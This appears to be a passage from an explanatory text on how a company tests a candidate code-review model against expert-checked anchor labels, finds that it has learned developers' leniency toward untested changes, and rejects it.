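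Three experts read the 24 reversals without knowing which version gave which verdict. They confirm the anchor label for all six fixes and 17 of the 18 breaks. The exception is a change to an automatically generated file, because the company no longer requires tests for such files. Counting it as a fix leaves 17 breaks and seven fixes. If breaks and fixes were equally likely, 17 or more breaks would occur about 3% of the time. The experts note the outdated label for the next revision.

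The engineers then look at why agreement rose. In a separate sample of recent work, most reversals again involve short changes without tests. Developers who see no scores now approve 58% of such changes, up from 40% in March, so hiding the scores would not restore the earlier standard. But 14% of the untested short changes that merged in spring had to be undone within 90 days, compared with 8% of short changes with tests. These outcomes support the experts, and the candidate has learned the developers' leniency.

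The company rejects the candidate. It keeps the current version rather than rolling it back, because that version still gets 27 of the 30 untested short changes right, compared with 29 for the version that experts checked in March. The engineers then remove from the training data any approvals given without a test, and prepare another candidate. If the experts had agreed with the candidate on most of the 18 breaks, the company would have delayed the decision and revised the anchor labels first.

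If the anchor items are typical of the week's work, deploying the rejected version would have added about 330 wrong verdicts a week, after the experts' correction. If each week the right verdict changes for one in 1,000 kinds of code change, keeping the current version for another week adds about ten wrong verdicts.
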